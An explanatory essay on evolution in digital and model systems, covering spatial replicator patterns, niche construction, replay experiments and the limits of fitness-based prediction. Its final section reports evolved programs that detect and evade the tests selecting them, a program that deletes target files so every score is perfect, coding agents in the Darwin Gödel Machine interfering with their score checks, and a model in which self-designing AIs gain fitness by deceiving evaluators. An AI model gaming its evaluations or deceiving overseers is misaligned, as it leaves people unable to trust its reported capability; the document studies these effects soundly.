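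Selection among spirals also favours molecules that give more help, whereas selection in a mixed population acts only on how much help a molecule receives, because all molecules benefit equally from the help it gives. The first ring to become established no longer has a permanent advantage, since a better one can take over if its spirals turn faster.

These results depend on the pattern lasting. In Boerlijst and Hogeweg's 1995 paper, helping also harms the helper, because each member suppresses the one that helps it. Help stays stronger than suppression only if *kd* is greater than *sr*, where *k* is the strength of help, *d* the decay rate, *s* the strength of suppression and *r* the rate of copying without help. With the rates above, *s* must be less than 0.25. Above that value, a ring with an even number of members breaks up into patches, and half of its members eventually disappear.

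Mutation is a more serious problem. Hogeweg notes that the early experiments mostly introduced invaders into an existing ring, and that hypercycles have only limited stability when mutations keep occurring. A spiral does not reproduce as a whole, so the system dies once its spirals are gone. Hogeweg therefore concludes that hypercycles do not solve the original problem of storing information, even in spatial models. The experiments on early death still show that a spatial pattern can reverse which variant wins.

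### Waves that give rise to new waves

Later models replaced the ring with only two kinds of molecule. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2009), in *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II*, simulated replicases, which copy other molecules, and parasites, which replicases copy but which copy nothing. A parasite alternates between an open state, when a replicase can copy it, and a folded state, when it cannot be copied. The parasites could evolve how much time they spent folded and how strongly they bound to replicases.

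In a mixed population, selection favours parasites that bind more strongly and spend less time folded. They eventually become so harmful that the system dies out. On a grid, the molecules form travelling waves instead. Replicases spread into empty space at the front, while parasites follow and leave empty space behind them.

The waves persist because they reproduce, vary and pass on their traits. The parasites within a wave become more harmful as it travels. But a new wave starts when a few replicases escape the parasites behind them, which is easier when those parasites are weak. Nearby parasites then infect the new wave, so it inherits its parent wave's weaker parasites.

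In the long run, the parasites evolved to spend more time folded. Folding had no function in this model and only stopped a parasite from being copied, so it would lower a score based on copying. But parasites that were often folded gave a small group of replicases more time to grow, which helped new waves start. The waves became smaller and more numerous.

Takeuchi and Hogeweg also put the same molecules into simulated vesicles, which are small compartments that grow, divide and die. When mutation rates were high and folding had no benefit for the vesicle, the parasites evolved in the opposite direction and spent less time folded. At low mutation rates, they evolved to fold more, as they had in the waves. Waves last a long time unless something hits them, so selection mainly favoured those that produced more new waves. Vesicles die easily when their contents become unstable, so selection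 favoured those that lasted longer. The direction of evolution therefore could not be predicted from the molecules alone.

### When stronger parasites improve copying

In *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) let the copying molecules, called replicators, evolve too. Replicators can evolve the rate at which they bind to others to copy them. A replicator cannot be copied while it is copying another, so binding reduces its own chance of being copied. Parasites are copied but do not copy others, and their advantage β measures how much more readily replicators bind to them than to each other.

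Without parasites, the binding rate fell to about 0.05, just above the death rate of 0.03. The population survived at that rate because groups that copied even less died out and neighbouring groups took their place. When the researchers mixed the population, it went extinct.

It would be natural to expect stronger parasites to make copying even less worthwhile. The opposite happened:

| Parasites' advantage β | Binding rate that evolved | Spatial pattern |
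|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or less | Fell to the minimum | Parasites died out |
| 1.1–1.4 | Rose slightly | Small, chaotic waves |
| 1.5–1.6 | Low or high, depending on the start | Either pattern |
| 1.7 or more | Rose to the maximum | Large, stable waves |

Strong parasites leave large empty areas, and replicators that bind more readily spread into them faster. To test this explanation, Colizzi and Hogeweg removed the parasites and cleared four large squares of the grid every 50 time units. The binding rate rose again, so the empty space was enough to produce the effect.

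Replicators can even need parasites to survive. In another version, copying took longer and the parasites could evolve their own advantage. When copying took 4.5 time units, the parasites became so weak that they died out. In some runs, the replicators then faced extinction too, because nothing maintained their binding rate. In others, they survived by evolving a parasite-like lineage of their own. When the researchers prevented β from falling below 1, both replicators and parasites persisted indefinitely. Testing the fitness of replicators without parasites would therefore remove something they needed.

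Similar effects appear when the molecules are programs. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, started with a hand-designed program that copies others. Short parasites appeared almost immediately and had an advantage because they took less time to copy. The replicators also became shorter, but then evolved a way to slow copying, which reduced the parasites' advantage. A fitness function that rewarded fast copying would have ranked this change as harmful.

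### Harvesters that follow the resource

Molecules in these models move at random, so their patterns come from where they copy and die. Organisms can also change who meets whom by choosing where to go. Yao and Cooney (2025), in *Spatial Pattern Formation in Eco-Evolutionary Games with Environment-Driven Motion*, modelled high-effort and low-effort harvesters that share a renewable resource, which the high-effort type depletes faster. An individual's payoff depends on the quality of the environment and on the share of each type around it, and a higher payoff means faster reproduction. Both types tend to move towards better environments.

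Without movement, the two types of harvester can coexist evenly across space. Yao and Cooney found that clusters form when low-effort harvesters respond more strongly than the other type to differences in environmental quality. They gather in good places and take less there, so those places improve and attract more of them. Inside a cluster, the environment is better, low-effort harvesters are more common and average payoffs are higher.

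But for some settings, the population as a whole ended up worse off than in the version without movement, with fewer harvesters, a lower average payoff and a lower average environmental quality. Measuring payoffs in one cluster, or forecasting from the well-mixed model, would make the population's prospects look too good. Yao and Cooney got these results by numerically solving equations for population densities, not by running an experiment with evolving programs. They also fixed each type's sensitivity to the environment, so the model does not show whether the movement that causes the damage would evolve.

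### Programs in 32 task areas

In other experiments, the spatial structure exists before the organisms do. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long. They divided the programs among 32 separate grids and gave each grid its own polynomial to calculate, such as *n*² + *n*. The software joined pairs of programs end to end, ran each result and split it back into two. It had no built-in copying, so a program reproduced only if its own code overwrote its partner with a copy.

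Before a program could interact, the software tested it on three inputs. A program that failed went on to interact with probability 0.3. One that passed did so with probability

1 − 0.3*k*/512,

where *k* is the average number of instructions it ran during the test, up to a limit of 512. A program that passed after 256 instructions therefore interacted with probability 0.85, or nearly three times as often as one that failed. In 95 per cent of pairings the partner was a neighbour on the same grid, and in the rest it came from anywhere in the population.

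At first, passing the test was a poor predictor of success. The earliest common replicators used all 32 bytes to copy themselves, leaving none for solving tasks. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could solve tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell. The number recovered when replicators evolved that needed only a few bytes for copying. The test score predicted success poorly because it did not measure the ability to copy, so this episode is not evidence that organisms had changed their environment.

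Replication also carried solutions from one grid to another. With no pairing between grids, the programs solved only the simplest tasks, those without powers of *n*. Pairing programs across grids 5 per cent of the time worked much better, but 50 per cent was too often for the harder tasks. Cicala and colleagues also gave single tasks to populations 32 times as large as one grid. These populations solved at most 15 tasks, all among the simplest, and partial credit for near misses made no significant difference.

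The benefit came from using simpler solutions as starting points for harder ones, much as simpler logical operations helped EQU evolve in Avida. A score for the harder task would give no credit to programs whose descendants later solved it. When Cicala and colleagues replaced the programs' own copying with exact copying by the software, the population solved more of the hard tasks. But with evolved copying, the lineages that solved a given task came from a wider range of other grids, so their routes were harder to predict.

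### Patterns that organisms make and patterns they are given

Whether organisms alter spatial structure depends on what the experimenter has fixed:

| System | Set by the experimenter | Changed by the organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Spirals and travelling waves | The grid and the rules for local copying and movement | The bands, the empty space and who lives beside whom |
| Vesicles | The boundaries and the size at which a vesicle divides | How fast each vesicle grows and when it dies |
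| Yao and Cooney's harvesters | How strongly each type responds to the environment | Where they gather and how good those places are |
| Cicala and colleagues' programs | The 32 grids, their tasks and the rate of pairing between them | How often they interact and which programs occupy nearby cells |

Organisms create the waves and the harvesters' clusters themselves. In the vesicle model, organisms influence a structure that the experimenter imposed. The 32-byte programs live in a fixed structure, as did the organisms in Taylor's grid model, which changed the conditions in patches but not how the patches were arranged. The programs can still raise their own rate of interaction. In a minority of runs, some evolved to detect when they were being tested and to stop early only then, which reduced the penalty for long calculations without interfering with copying.

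### Scoring the whole pattern

If selection acts on spirals, perhaps a fitness function should score spirals instead of molecules, which would restore some of the lost predictability. Among stable spirals, those that rotate faster win, so selection works as if it were maximising rotation speed. Early death is then no longer puzzling, because a molecule's decay rate matters through its effect on that speed.

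To use such a score in advance, a forecaster would have to know that spirals will form and last, which depends on the number of members in the ring, the balance between help and suppression, and which mutations occur. They would also need to know how each trait affects rotation. Testing molecules one at a time doesn't reveal any of this, and the easiest way to learn it may be to run the whole system.

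It is also hard to know which property of a pattern to score. For travelling waves, Colizzi and Hogeweg found that selection favours the production of new waves when parasites are weak and the survival of existing waves when parasites are strong. In some runs where the parasites also evolved, the system shifted from weak to strong parasites by itself. A score that was right at the start of such a run would have become wrong later, even though it measured whole waves.

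Takeuchi and Hogeweg observed that a wave usually ends by colliding with another, so its survival depends on how many other waves there are. Waves with weaker parasites produce more offspring but leave less empty space between them. If the parasites become too weak, stronger ones can spread through the whole area and displace them. Measuring fitness for waves instead of molecules therefore doesn't solve the original problem, because a wave's success still depends on which other waves are present.

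Cicala and colleagues' experiment suggests that a group-level forecast can require a lot of prior knowledge. They tried to guide a whole population through a sequence of tasks. A sequence that went from easier to harder polynomials did worse on the quadratic and cubic tasks than one that followed a common route between the grids. But they had identified that route by tracing lineages through earlier runs, in which populations had already found it.

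## How much of the outcome can still be predicted?

The strongest objection to the argument against fixed fitness functions is probably that standard evolutionary theory does not treat fitness as fixed. Biologists have long let it depend on the environment, including the parts that organisms change. If a fixed score predicts the wrong winner, they can reply that the forecaster chose a bad measure of fitness and that a better one would have worked.

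### Is the problem just a bad measure?

In 1982, Richard Dawkins introduced the term "extended phenotype" for the effects that genes have outside the body. It lets biologists count changes to the environment as traits. Selection favours genes for building dams if the beavers that carry them leave more offspring, just as it favours genes for sharp teeth. The same approach works for the hyper-parasites in Tierra, which capture the processors of visiting parasites. A measure of fitness that included this extra processor time would rank them correctly.

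Prediction works less well when the change is a by-product that mainly affects others. Forecasts still have to account for by-products, because they alter selection on other traits and other species. Advocates of niche construction theory describe this effect on the web page *What's new about niche construction theory?*, in reply to Dawkins's 2004 complaint that the theory confuses by-products with changes that benefit the organism making them. In the Avida experiment with two by-products, each type fed on what the other released, and this affected the outcome whether or not the release helped the organism that made it.

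A trait that changes the environment can spread even if it isn't useful to its bearer. The advocates cite a 2006 model by Silver and Di Paolo in which organisms mate and disperse locally. As a result, genes that alter the environment tend to stay near genes that do well in the altered environment, and the two spread together.

Fromhage and Houston defend standard theory on other grounds. They point out that Darwin devoted a book to earthworms and the soil they make, so biologists had hardly overlooked such effects. They accept that organisms and environments change each other, but argue that only organisms adapt. A cheetah that makes a kill changes its surroundings by adding meat to them. But if somebody regularly supplied cheetahs with dead prey, their long legs and light bodies would no longer be useful. Selection favours traits that raise organisms' fitness, but no comparable process makes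 the environment suit the organisms.

One proposed measure of fitness accounts for change by weighting each of an organism's offspring by its reproductive value, meaning its expected contribution to later generations. If a population doubles in a year, an offspring born at the end of the year counts for about half as much as an equally healthy one born at the start, because it makes up a smaller share of the population. The measure is sound, but using it to forecast requires knowing in advance how the population will grow and which offspring will do well in the environment to come.

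Fromhage and Houston do not claim to have removed this difficulty, and they call predictions based only on traits "necessarily heuristic". But they add that some traits stay useful while much else changes. A predator needs sharp eyes and fast reflexes whether the climate warms or cools. In Tierra, selection likewise kept improving copying efficiency as hosts and parasites came and went. Efficient copying cannot be predicted everywhere, though, because replicators in another system evolved to copy more slowly, which reduced their parasites' advantage.

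Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, examines whether selection maximises fitness in general. Mean fitness can fall, as the dispute over Fisher's theorem showed. A population can even settle at a fitness minimum and then split into diverging groups. Birch suggests looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions. The optimisation theorem helps with this because it gives the exact conditions under which a score based only on traits can work.

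### When past generations decide what selection favours

The best reply to the objection comes from models of ecological inheritance, in which, as Uller and Helantera (2017) put it, activity in generation *t* causes selection in generation *t* + *n*. *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 1996) models this with two genes. One determines whether an organism builds up a resource, and the other determines how well it does when the resource is common or scarce. *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 2001) uses the same equations with a learned habit in place of the first gene.

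Let *x* be the share of organisms that build. The resource level *R* is the average of *x* over the last *n* generations:

*R* = (*x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁ + … + *x*ₜ₋ₙ₊₁)/*n*.

The original organisms reproduce sexually, but an asexual version is simpler and closer to most digital organisms. Suppose type A multiplies by 1 + 0.3*R* in each generation and type B by 1 + 0.3(1 − *R*). Selection then favours A when *R* is above 0.5 and B when it is below.

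Suppose also that *n* is 20 and that no organism has built anything for a long time. Then every organism starts to build, and *R* rises by 0.05 per generation. B keeps its advantage for nine generations, during which the ratio of A to B falls to less than a third of its starting value. A gains from the 11th generation onwards, but the ratio does not return to its starting value until the 19th. If all the organisms stop building once *R* has reached 1, A still keeps its advantage for another nine generations. Biologists call the delay before A gains "inertia" and A's continued advantage after building stops "momentum".

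A delay can also change the final outcome. Laland and colleagues find that when the building habit spreads slowly, the type that selection will eventually favour can first fall to a frequency below one in ten million. An Avida world of 3,600 organisms would have lost that type long before selection began to favour it.

Feedback can also reverse selection that comes from outside. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1999), in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology*, let the resource renew and run down by itself as well as through the organisms' activity. Suppose that 90 per cent of the resource carries over from one generation to the next, that the organisms use up a fraction *c* of what carries over, and that outside processes add 0.1. The resource settles at

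*R* = 0.1/(1 − 0.9(1 − *c*)).

Let outside conditions favour A, so that A multiplies by 1.1 + 0.3*R* and B by 0.9 + 0.3(1 − *R*).

| Fraction used up, *c* | Resource level | Growth of A | Growth of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.400 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.155 | 1.145 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 1.147 | 1.153 |

A has a huge lead when tested with a full supply. If the organisms use up half of what carries over, the resource drops by more than four-fifths and A still wins, but if they use up slightly more, B wins. A forecaster therefore has to know the size of the feedback quite precisely when two types are this close. This helps explain why even weak niche construction could change the outcome in the 1999 models.

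The middle row uses settings from one of Laland and colleagues' examples. In their sexual model, organisms that inherit a different version of the gene from each parent do worse at this resource level than organisms with two copies of either version. The version that starts common enough therefore wins, so the forecaster would also need to know the starting shares.

Feedback can also cause errors in predicting how fast traits will evolve. In the models of *Niche construction in quantitative traits* (2022), traits change at a significantly different pace when organisms affect each other through the environment, and the difference is greater when the effects of earlier generations are included. This happens even if niche construction does not alter which trait values are fittest, so a researcher could correctly predict which trait value will win but be badly wrong about when.

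### What each side establishes

The time-lag models are part of standard theory, so they do not refute it. Laland and colleagues added an equation for the resource to an ordinary two-gene model. In *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), critics and an advocate agree that niche construction theory is not logically necessary for making predictions. The critics conclude that standard theory could yield all the same predictions, but the advocate expects the two frameworks to lead to different ones in practice, because a framework influences what researchers look for.

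That last claim is about researchers' habits, and it may be true. But if both sides use the same equations, they will make the same forecast, even when they disagree about whether niche construction should count as an evolutionary process alongside natural selection.

In the first example, two populations can contain exactly the same organisms, all of them building, and still evolve in opposite directions. One has been building for five generations, so *R* is 0.25 and B spreads. The other has been building for 15, so *R* is 0.75 and A spreads. Neither scoring the organisms nor listing them all can distinguish the two populations, so a forecaster has to measure the resource or know its history.

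The objection is right that fitness can take the environment into account, and a measure that does so will predict well in the short run. But this does not make a score fixed in advance a good predictor. Forecasting further ahead requires modelling how the organisms and their environment change together, as in Lewontin's second pair of equations. The prediction then comes mostly from the model of the whole system, and fitness is one of the quantities it calculates.

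### Restarting evolution from saved points

When no such model exists, researchers can estimate what was predictable by rerunning evolution. In a replay experiment, they save a population at several points in its history, restart it many times from each, and count how often a given result appears. Microbiologists developed the method with frozen bacteria. They used it on a population of *E. coli* that had evolved the rare ability to feed on citrate, and found that earlier mutations had made this ability more likely to evolve.

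In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) applied the method to programs evolving to solve a small problem. A program had to label a number as small if it was below 1,000, large if it was above 2,000, and neither otherwise. Each population had 500 programs and evolved for 200 generations. A program's fitness was the percentage of 100 test cases it passed.

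Only 3 of 1,000 populations produced a perfect program, and 529 never got past 75 per cent. Ferguson and Lalejini then restarted each of the three successful populations 100 times from every generation before its solution appeared, for a total of more than 36,000 runs. The share of restarts from a given generation that succeeded estimates how likely success was at that point.

| Population | Main rise in the chance of success | Highest fitness at that time |
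|---|---|---|
| A | From 1% to 40% at generation 39 | Stayed at 75% |
| B | From 5% to 62% at generation 93 | Rose from 75% to 76% |
| C | Only around generation 170, just before the solution | Had reached 99% |

In population A, the highest fitness jumped from 48 to 75 per cent at generation 28, but the chance of success barely changed. The chance of success jumped eleven generations later, without a jump in fitness. Someone who tracked only the highest fitness would have become optimistic too early. In population C, the chance of success sometimes fell as the population evolved.

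With 100 restarts, these estimates are rough. A true chance of about 3 per cent could produce no successes in 100, but random error cannot plausibly explain a jump from 1 to 40 per cent. The cause of that jump is unknown. The lineage that came to dominate population A had no mutation in that generation, so something may have changed elsewhere in the population.

The test cases stayed the same throughout, but the experiment still had some feedback. The software chose parents by taking the test cases in random order and keeping only the programs that did best on each. A program that passes a case few others can pass may therefore reproduce despite a modest total score, but it loses that advantage as more programs evolve to pass that case.

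Replays in Avida have given similar results. Ferguson and Lalejini describe an earlier study, which Ferguson worked on, of how organisms evolved to learn by association. One harmful mutation raised the chance of evolving this ability by 64 percentage points, and it occurred 26 steps earlier in the lineage than the mutation that produced the ability.

In 2008, Gabriel Yedid, Charles Ofria and Richard Lenski replayed evolution in Avida communities after a mass extinction. A period of scarce resources had eliminated the complex operation EQU, and some communities later evolved it again. The researchers started one set of replays from the most common surviving descendant of the organisms that had performed EQU, and another from the survivor whose descendants had regained it. They found that chance, history, the survivors' genomes and their ecological surroundings could all help or hinder its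 return. Knowing that a lineage descended from organisms that had performed EQU was not enough to predict whether it would recover the ability.

A replay can mislead if the saved state is incomplete. Ferguson and Lalejini advise saving every genome, its position and any information about the environment, because small samples bias the results and interactions among organisms may be lost. In the time-lag models, for example, replays could favour the wrong type every time if an experimenter saved all the organisms but restarted them with a fresh supply of the resource. Because the replays agreed with each other, the mistake would look like a reliable result.

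### Chance and rugged landscapes

Some outcomes are hard to predict even if organisms do not change their environment. A new type has to survive while it is rare, and being fitter does not guarantee this. Suppose that organisms in a large population have one offspring each on average, while a mutant and its descendants average 1.1. If each organism's number of offspring varies independently, following a Poisson distribution, the mutant's lineage survives in only about 18 per cent of cases, even though a perfectly accurate fitness score would rank the mutant first.

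The order of mutations adds more uncertainty. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, point out that even when mutations do not change each other's effect on fitness and the landscape has a single peak, only the endpoint is predictable. The route remains uncertain because ten beneficial mutations can occur in more than 3.6 million orders.

When the effect of one mutation depends on others, the endpoint can become uncertain too. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with two-letter genomes. Changing the second letter from B to D improves a genome that begins with A but harms one that begins with C. From CD, a population can improve by changing either letter. Changing the first takes it to AD, which is a peak, while changing the second takes it to CB, from which it can climb to a different peak. The peak it reaches may depend on which mutation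 comes first. The 529 populations that stopped at 75 per cent in Ferguson and Lalejini's experiment probably got stuck in a similar way.

Recombination can also make forecasts wrong. Birch cites a 1964 model by the statistician Patrick Moran in which every genotype has constant fitness, but mean fitness still falls. Selection favours genes that did well in the parents, but sexual reproduction puts them into new combinations that may do worse. Genetic algorithms that splice genomes together have the same problem, while programs that only copy themselves do not.

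Variation between runs is therefore weak evidence of niche construction. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest "engineered replays", in which experimenters change one part of the saved state or the rules before restarting. Experimenters could isolate feedback by restarting the same saved population many times as real runs and many times as sham runs like Sharma's. If the outcomes vary equally in both sets, and the same types tend to win, most of the uncertainty probably comes from mutation and chance.

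### What repeats from run to run

In several of the experiments already described, the general result was repeatable but the details varied. Avida populations at intermediate resource levels reliably evolved several species, but those species did not always divide the resources in the same way. In Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's row of 100 niches, one could have confidently predicted that a population able to alter its niches would leave the centre, but could have predicted the direction little better than by chance.

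Feedback helps make the general outcome repeatable. If a species dies out in a community with depletable resources, the resources it used build up again and another species can use them. The number of species can then recover, even though the new species is different. Chance would matter much more if types were equally fit and nothing favoured the rare ones, because their shares would drift until one type took over. The dependence on other organisms that makes a fixed fitness score unreliable can therefore make the community as a whole more predictable.

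Some evidence from nature supports this stabilising effect. *What’s new about niche construction theory?* cites a 2020 analysis by Clark and colleagues, which pooled measurements of natural selection from many studies. Selection from conditions that organisms regulate was weaker and less variable than selection from conditions that change independently. Digital organisms don't always show this effect. In one version of Taylor's grid model, feedback was followed by large, erratic swings in genome length.

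Researchers can often predict the probability of an outcome even when they cannot predict the result of a single run. Walker's counts of how often EQU evolved should give roughly the right proportions for another batch of runs under the same settings, but Walker had to run the system to obtain those counts.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Such proportions can be useful even if evolution never settles down, but it is then harder to predict what a population will look like on a given date. Wortel, Peters and Stenseth (2019), in *Coupled fast and slow feedbacks lead to continual evolution*, proved that evolution can continue forever in a constant physical environment. In their example, a species lives on two kinds of host. Individuals do better when many others choose the same host, perhaps because they find mates more easily, so most of the population soon gathers on one. That host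 slowly builds up defences. Eventually the population switches to the other host, the first host's defences decline, and the population switches back.

The cycle persists when both mutation and the hosts' response are slow enough. With a faster response and more mutation, the simulated population settled into a steady mix, and with no mutation one type died out. A forecaster who always predicted that the common type would stay common would be right nearly all the time but would miss every switch. When Wortel and colleagues gave the species two traits, each with its own slow feedback, the switches generally became irregular, so counting the generations since the last switch no longer reliably predicted when the next would come.

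In 2014, Doebeli and Ispolatov modelled organisms whose traits jointly determine how they interact with others, so the fitness of any combination of traits depends on which combinations are present. They found that chaotic evolution became more common as the number of interacting traits grew, and was very common when there were many. In chaotic evolution, two populations that start almost alike soon evolve along quite different paths, even though the rules contain no randomness.

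Part of the reason is geometric. Suppose a population's current traits fully determine where it evolves next. With one trait, it can only move up or down a line, so it cannot return to a value it has left. With two, it can cycle, but its path cannot cross itself, because the population would then have to go in two directions from the same point. This rules out chaos. With three or more, the path can pass over and under itself without ever repeating, so chaos is possible. The traits must also interact, because if each evolved independently, each could be predicted separately, as in the one-trait case.

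In a chaotic system, a small error *e* in measuring the starting point grows roughly as *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*), where *d* is the time in which errors double. Suppose errors double every 100 generations and the starting measurement is off by 1 per cent. After 100 generations the error is 2 per cent, and the forecast is still good. After 500 the error is 32 per cent, which may make the forecast useless. Measuring ten times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only about 330 generations, and another tenfold improvement would add the same. Even the most careful measurement of the organisms can therefore make only short forecasts accurate.

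Researchers may still be able to predict which trait values the population will have and how often, much as a climate forecast can describe a typical January without predicting the weather on a particular day. Doebeli and Ispolatov worked with mathematical models, so their result does not show how soon forecasts would fail in a system like Avida. That depends on how many of its organisms' traits interact in this way and how quickly errors grow.

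Unlike the weather, many digital evolution systems can be saved in their exact state, including the starting number for the random number generator, and rerun to produce precisely the same history. This eliminates measurement error, but the experimenter still has to run the system to learn the outcome. A forecast must be faster than the run itself to help guide it. Ferguson and Lalejini point out that replays are too slow, since estimating a population's prospects from many restarts takes longer than letting the original run finish.

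## What happens when evolving systems affect the test that selects them?

Replays are slow, so experimenters usually test candidates and use the scores to choose which ones reproduce. The test then becomes part of the selection environment, and any trait that improves the score can spread, even if the experimenter didn't mean to measure it. Some candidates behave differently during the test, while others alter the test or the records it uses. Candidates can also change the rest of the population or the judges, so a later test of the same candidate gives a different result.

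### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an Avida experiment in which organisms evolved to evade the test that selected them. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, while preventing them from also evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, the software paused, ran the mutant alone in a test environment and measured its replication rate. It removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

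Replication rates stayed level at first but later began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they read those numbers. The software therefore recorded no improvement and left these organisms in the population, where the inputs were different and they replicated quickly.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the population received. Replication rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only part of the time. Suppose a task doubles an organism's replication rate and a mutant performs it in half of its lifetimes. The mutant has an even chance of passing the test, and if it passes, its lineage replicates about 1.5 times as fast as before in every later generation, without being tested again. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates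 along each lineage as it evolved.

The organisms in this case had not changed anything outside themselves. The test correctly measured their behavior in the test environment, but that behavior no longer predicted what they did elsewhere. Some of the 32-byte programs in Cicala and colleagues' experiment evolved a similar response, stopping early only when they were being tested.

### Programs that alter the check

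A program can also get an undeserved score from a test that it leaves unchanged. Lehman and colleagues report a case in which an evolutionary system was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the test counted as sorted. The fitness function was badly designed, and scoring the program again would have given the same wrong result.

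In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with target outputs stored in text files. One program deleted those files when it ran, and the fitness function then gave every program a perfect score. This is niche construction, since the deletion raised the other programs' scores without changing their code. Because all the scores were now equal, selection could no longer favor one program over another.

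*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read, edit and run files. The system is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice for most changes, so the system uses tests instead.

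The system starts with one agent and repeats four steps:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have produced few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The software tests the new agent on coding problems and archives it if it can still edit code.

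The language model inside the agents stays the same, while the code around it evolves, including the agents' tools and the order in which they do things. Every archived agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent, however low its score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python software, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Agents had evolved finer control over which lines of a file they viewed and edited, and a routine for making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. When Zhang and colleagues made the original agent do all the rewriting, gains soon tapered off. When they removed the archive, each agent could build only on the latest one, and a single bad change made further progress harder.

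Most of the gain seems to reflect real skill. An agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which it had never encountered, about twice the original agent's score. The improvements also carried over when Zhang and colleagues put a different language model inside the agent. But some variants raised a score by interfering with the check that produced it, so a high score alone doesn't show that a variant has improved.

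Even when nothing interfered with the score, it was an imperfect guide to a lineage's prospects. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have ended the lineage at the first of these ancestors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides selection with a measure of the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

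The agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that other systems, such as Hyperagents, let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This widens what can evolve, but it does not necessarily let the agents control the benchmark or which agents reproduce.

### When AIs design their descendants

Kenneth Harris, who wrote *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks where such a process would lead in the long run. In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness, *f*. But people do not decide what the descendants are. Each program designs its own, and *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* designs program *n*. If *y* is the amount of each program, then

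*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*),

where the sum is over all possible parents *m*. The programs form an endlessly branching tree, because the model assumes that no line of descent ever comes back to an earlier design.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but it and its descendants only design programs with a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1 and designs programs with a fitness of 2, which go on designing programs as fit as themselves. If the two start out equally common, their lineages grow as follows:

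| Generation | A's lineage | B's lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 |

A test of the two original programs ranks A three times as high as B, yet B's lineage makes up over 99 per cent of the population by the tenth generation. The number that does predict the winner is the lineage exponent,

*g* = lim *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*),

where *Z*(*s*) is the size of a lineage after *s* generations and the limit is for *s* growing without bound. It is the lineage's average growth factor per generation, calculated as a geometric mean. In the example, *g* is 1 for A and 2 for B. A lineage with a higher exponent eventually takes over from one with a lower exponent. Some lineages have no single exponent, because they alternate for ever between longer and longer periods of fast and slow growth.

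A single test of a program cannot determine its lineage exponent, because the exponent depends on everything the program's descendants will design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure has a similar purpose, but it has to estimate a lineage's prospects from finite evidence.

Mean fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. Selection still pushes it up, as in Fisher's theorem, but each generation also replaces parents with programs that may be better or worse. In the simplest case, every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is less fit than its parent. There are then no alternatives to select from, and fitness can fall to zero. The model's basic assumptions allow an AI to keep designing worse successors, though that seems odd.

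Harris proves that fitness approaches its highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy is as fit as the original and designs only further copies of itself.

Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 0.1. The locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 include at least one line of copies that grows by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation. The rest of the population cannot grow that fast by itself. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less have too few offspring. Fitter programs that are not locked lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, so they grow by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The locked group therefore takes over. The same reasoning applies to 1.99 or any other value just below 2, so mean fitness approaches 2.

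Mean fitness can keep fluctuating even if every program has a chance of producing offspring at least as fit as itself, because those offspring may design worse programs in turn. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive offers some of the same protection as locking, because good agents remain available after a bad change, but it doesn't fill the population with exact copies of them.

The result also fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may then be so fit that its offspring outweigh all earlier programs, even if most of those offspring are useless.

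High fitness may also come from deceiving the people who award it. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and deception. If the two evolve independently and the conditions above hold, both approach their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, total fitness approaches 13. A program that reaches 13 has the maximum of both, so an evaluator who took its fitness as a measure of capability would overestimate its capability by 3.

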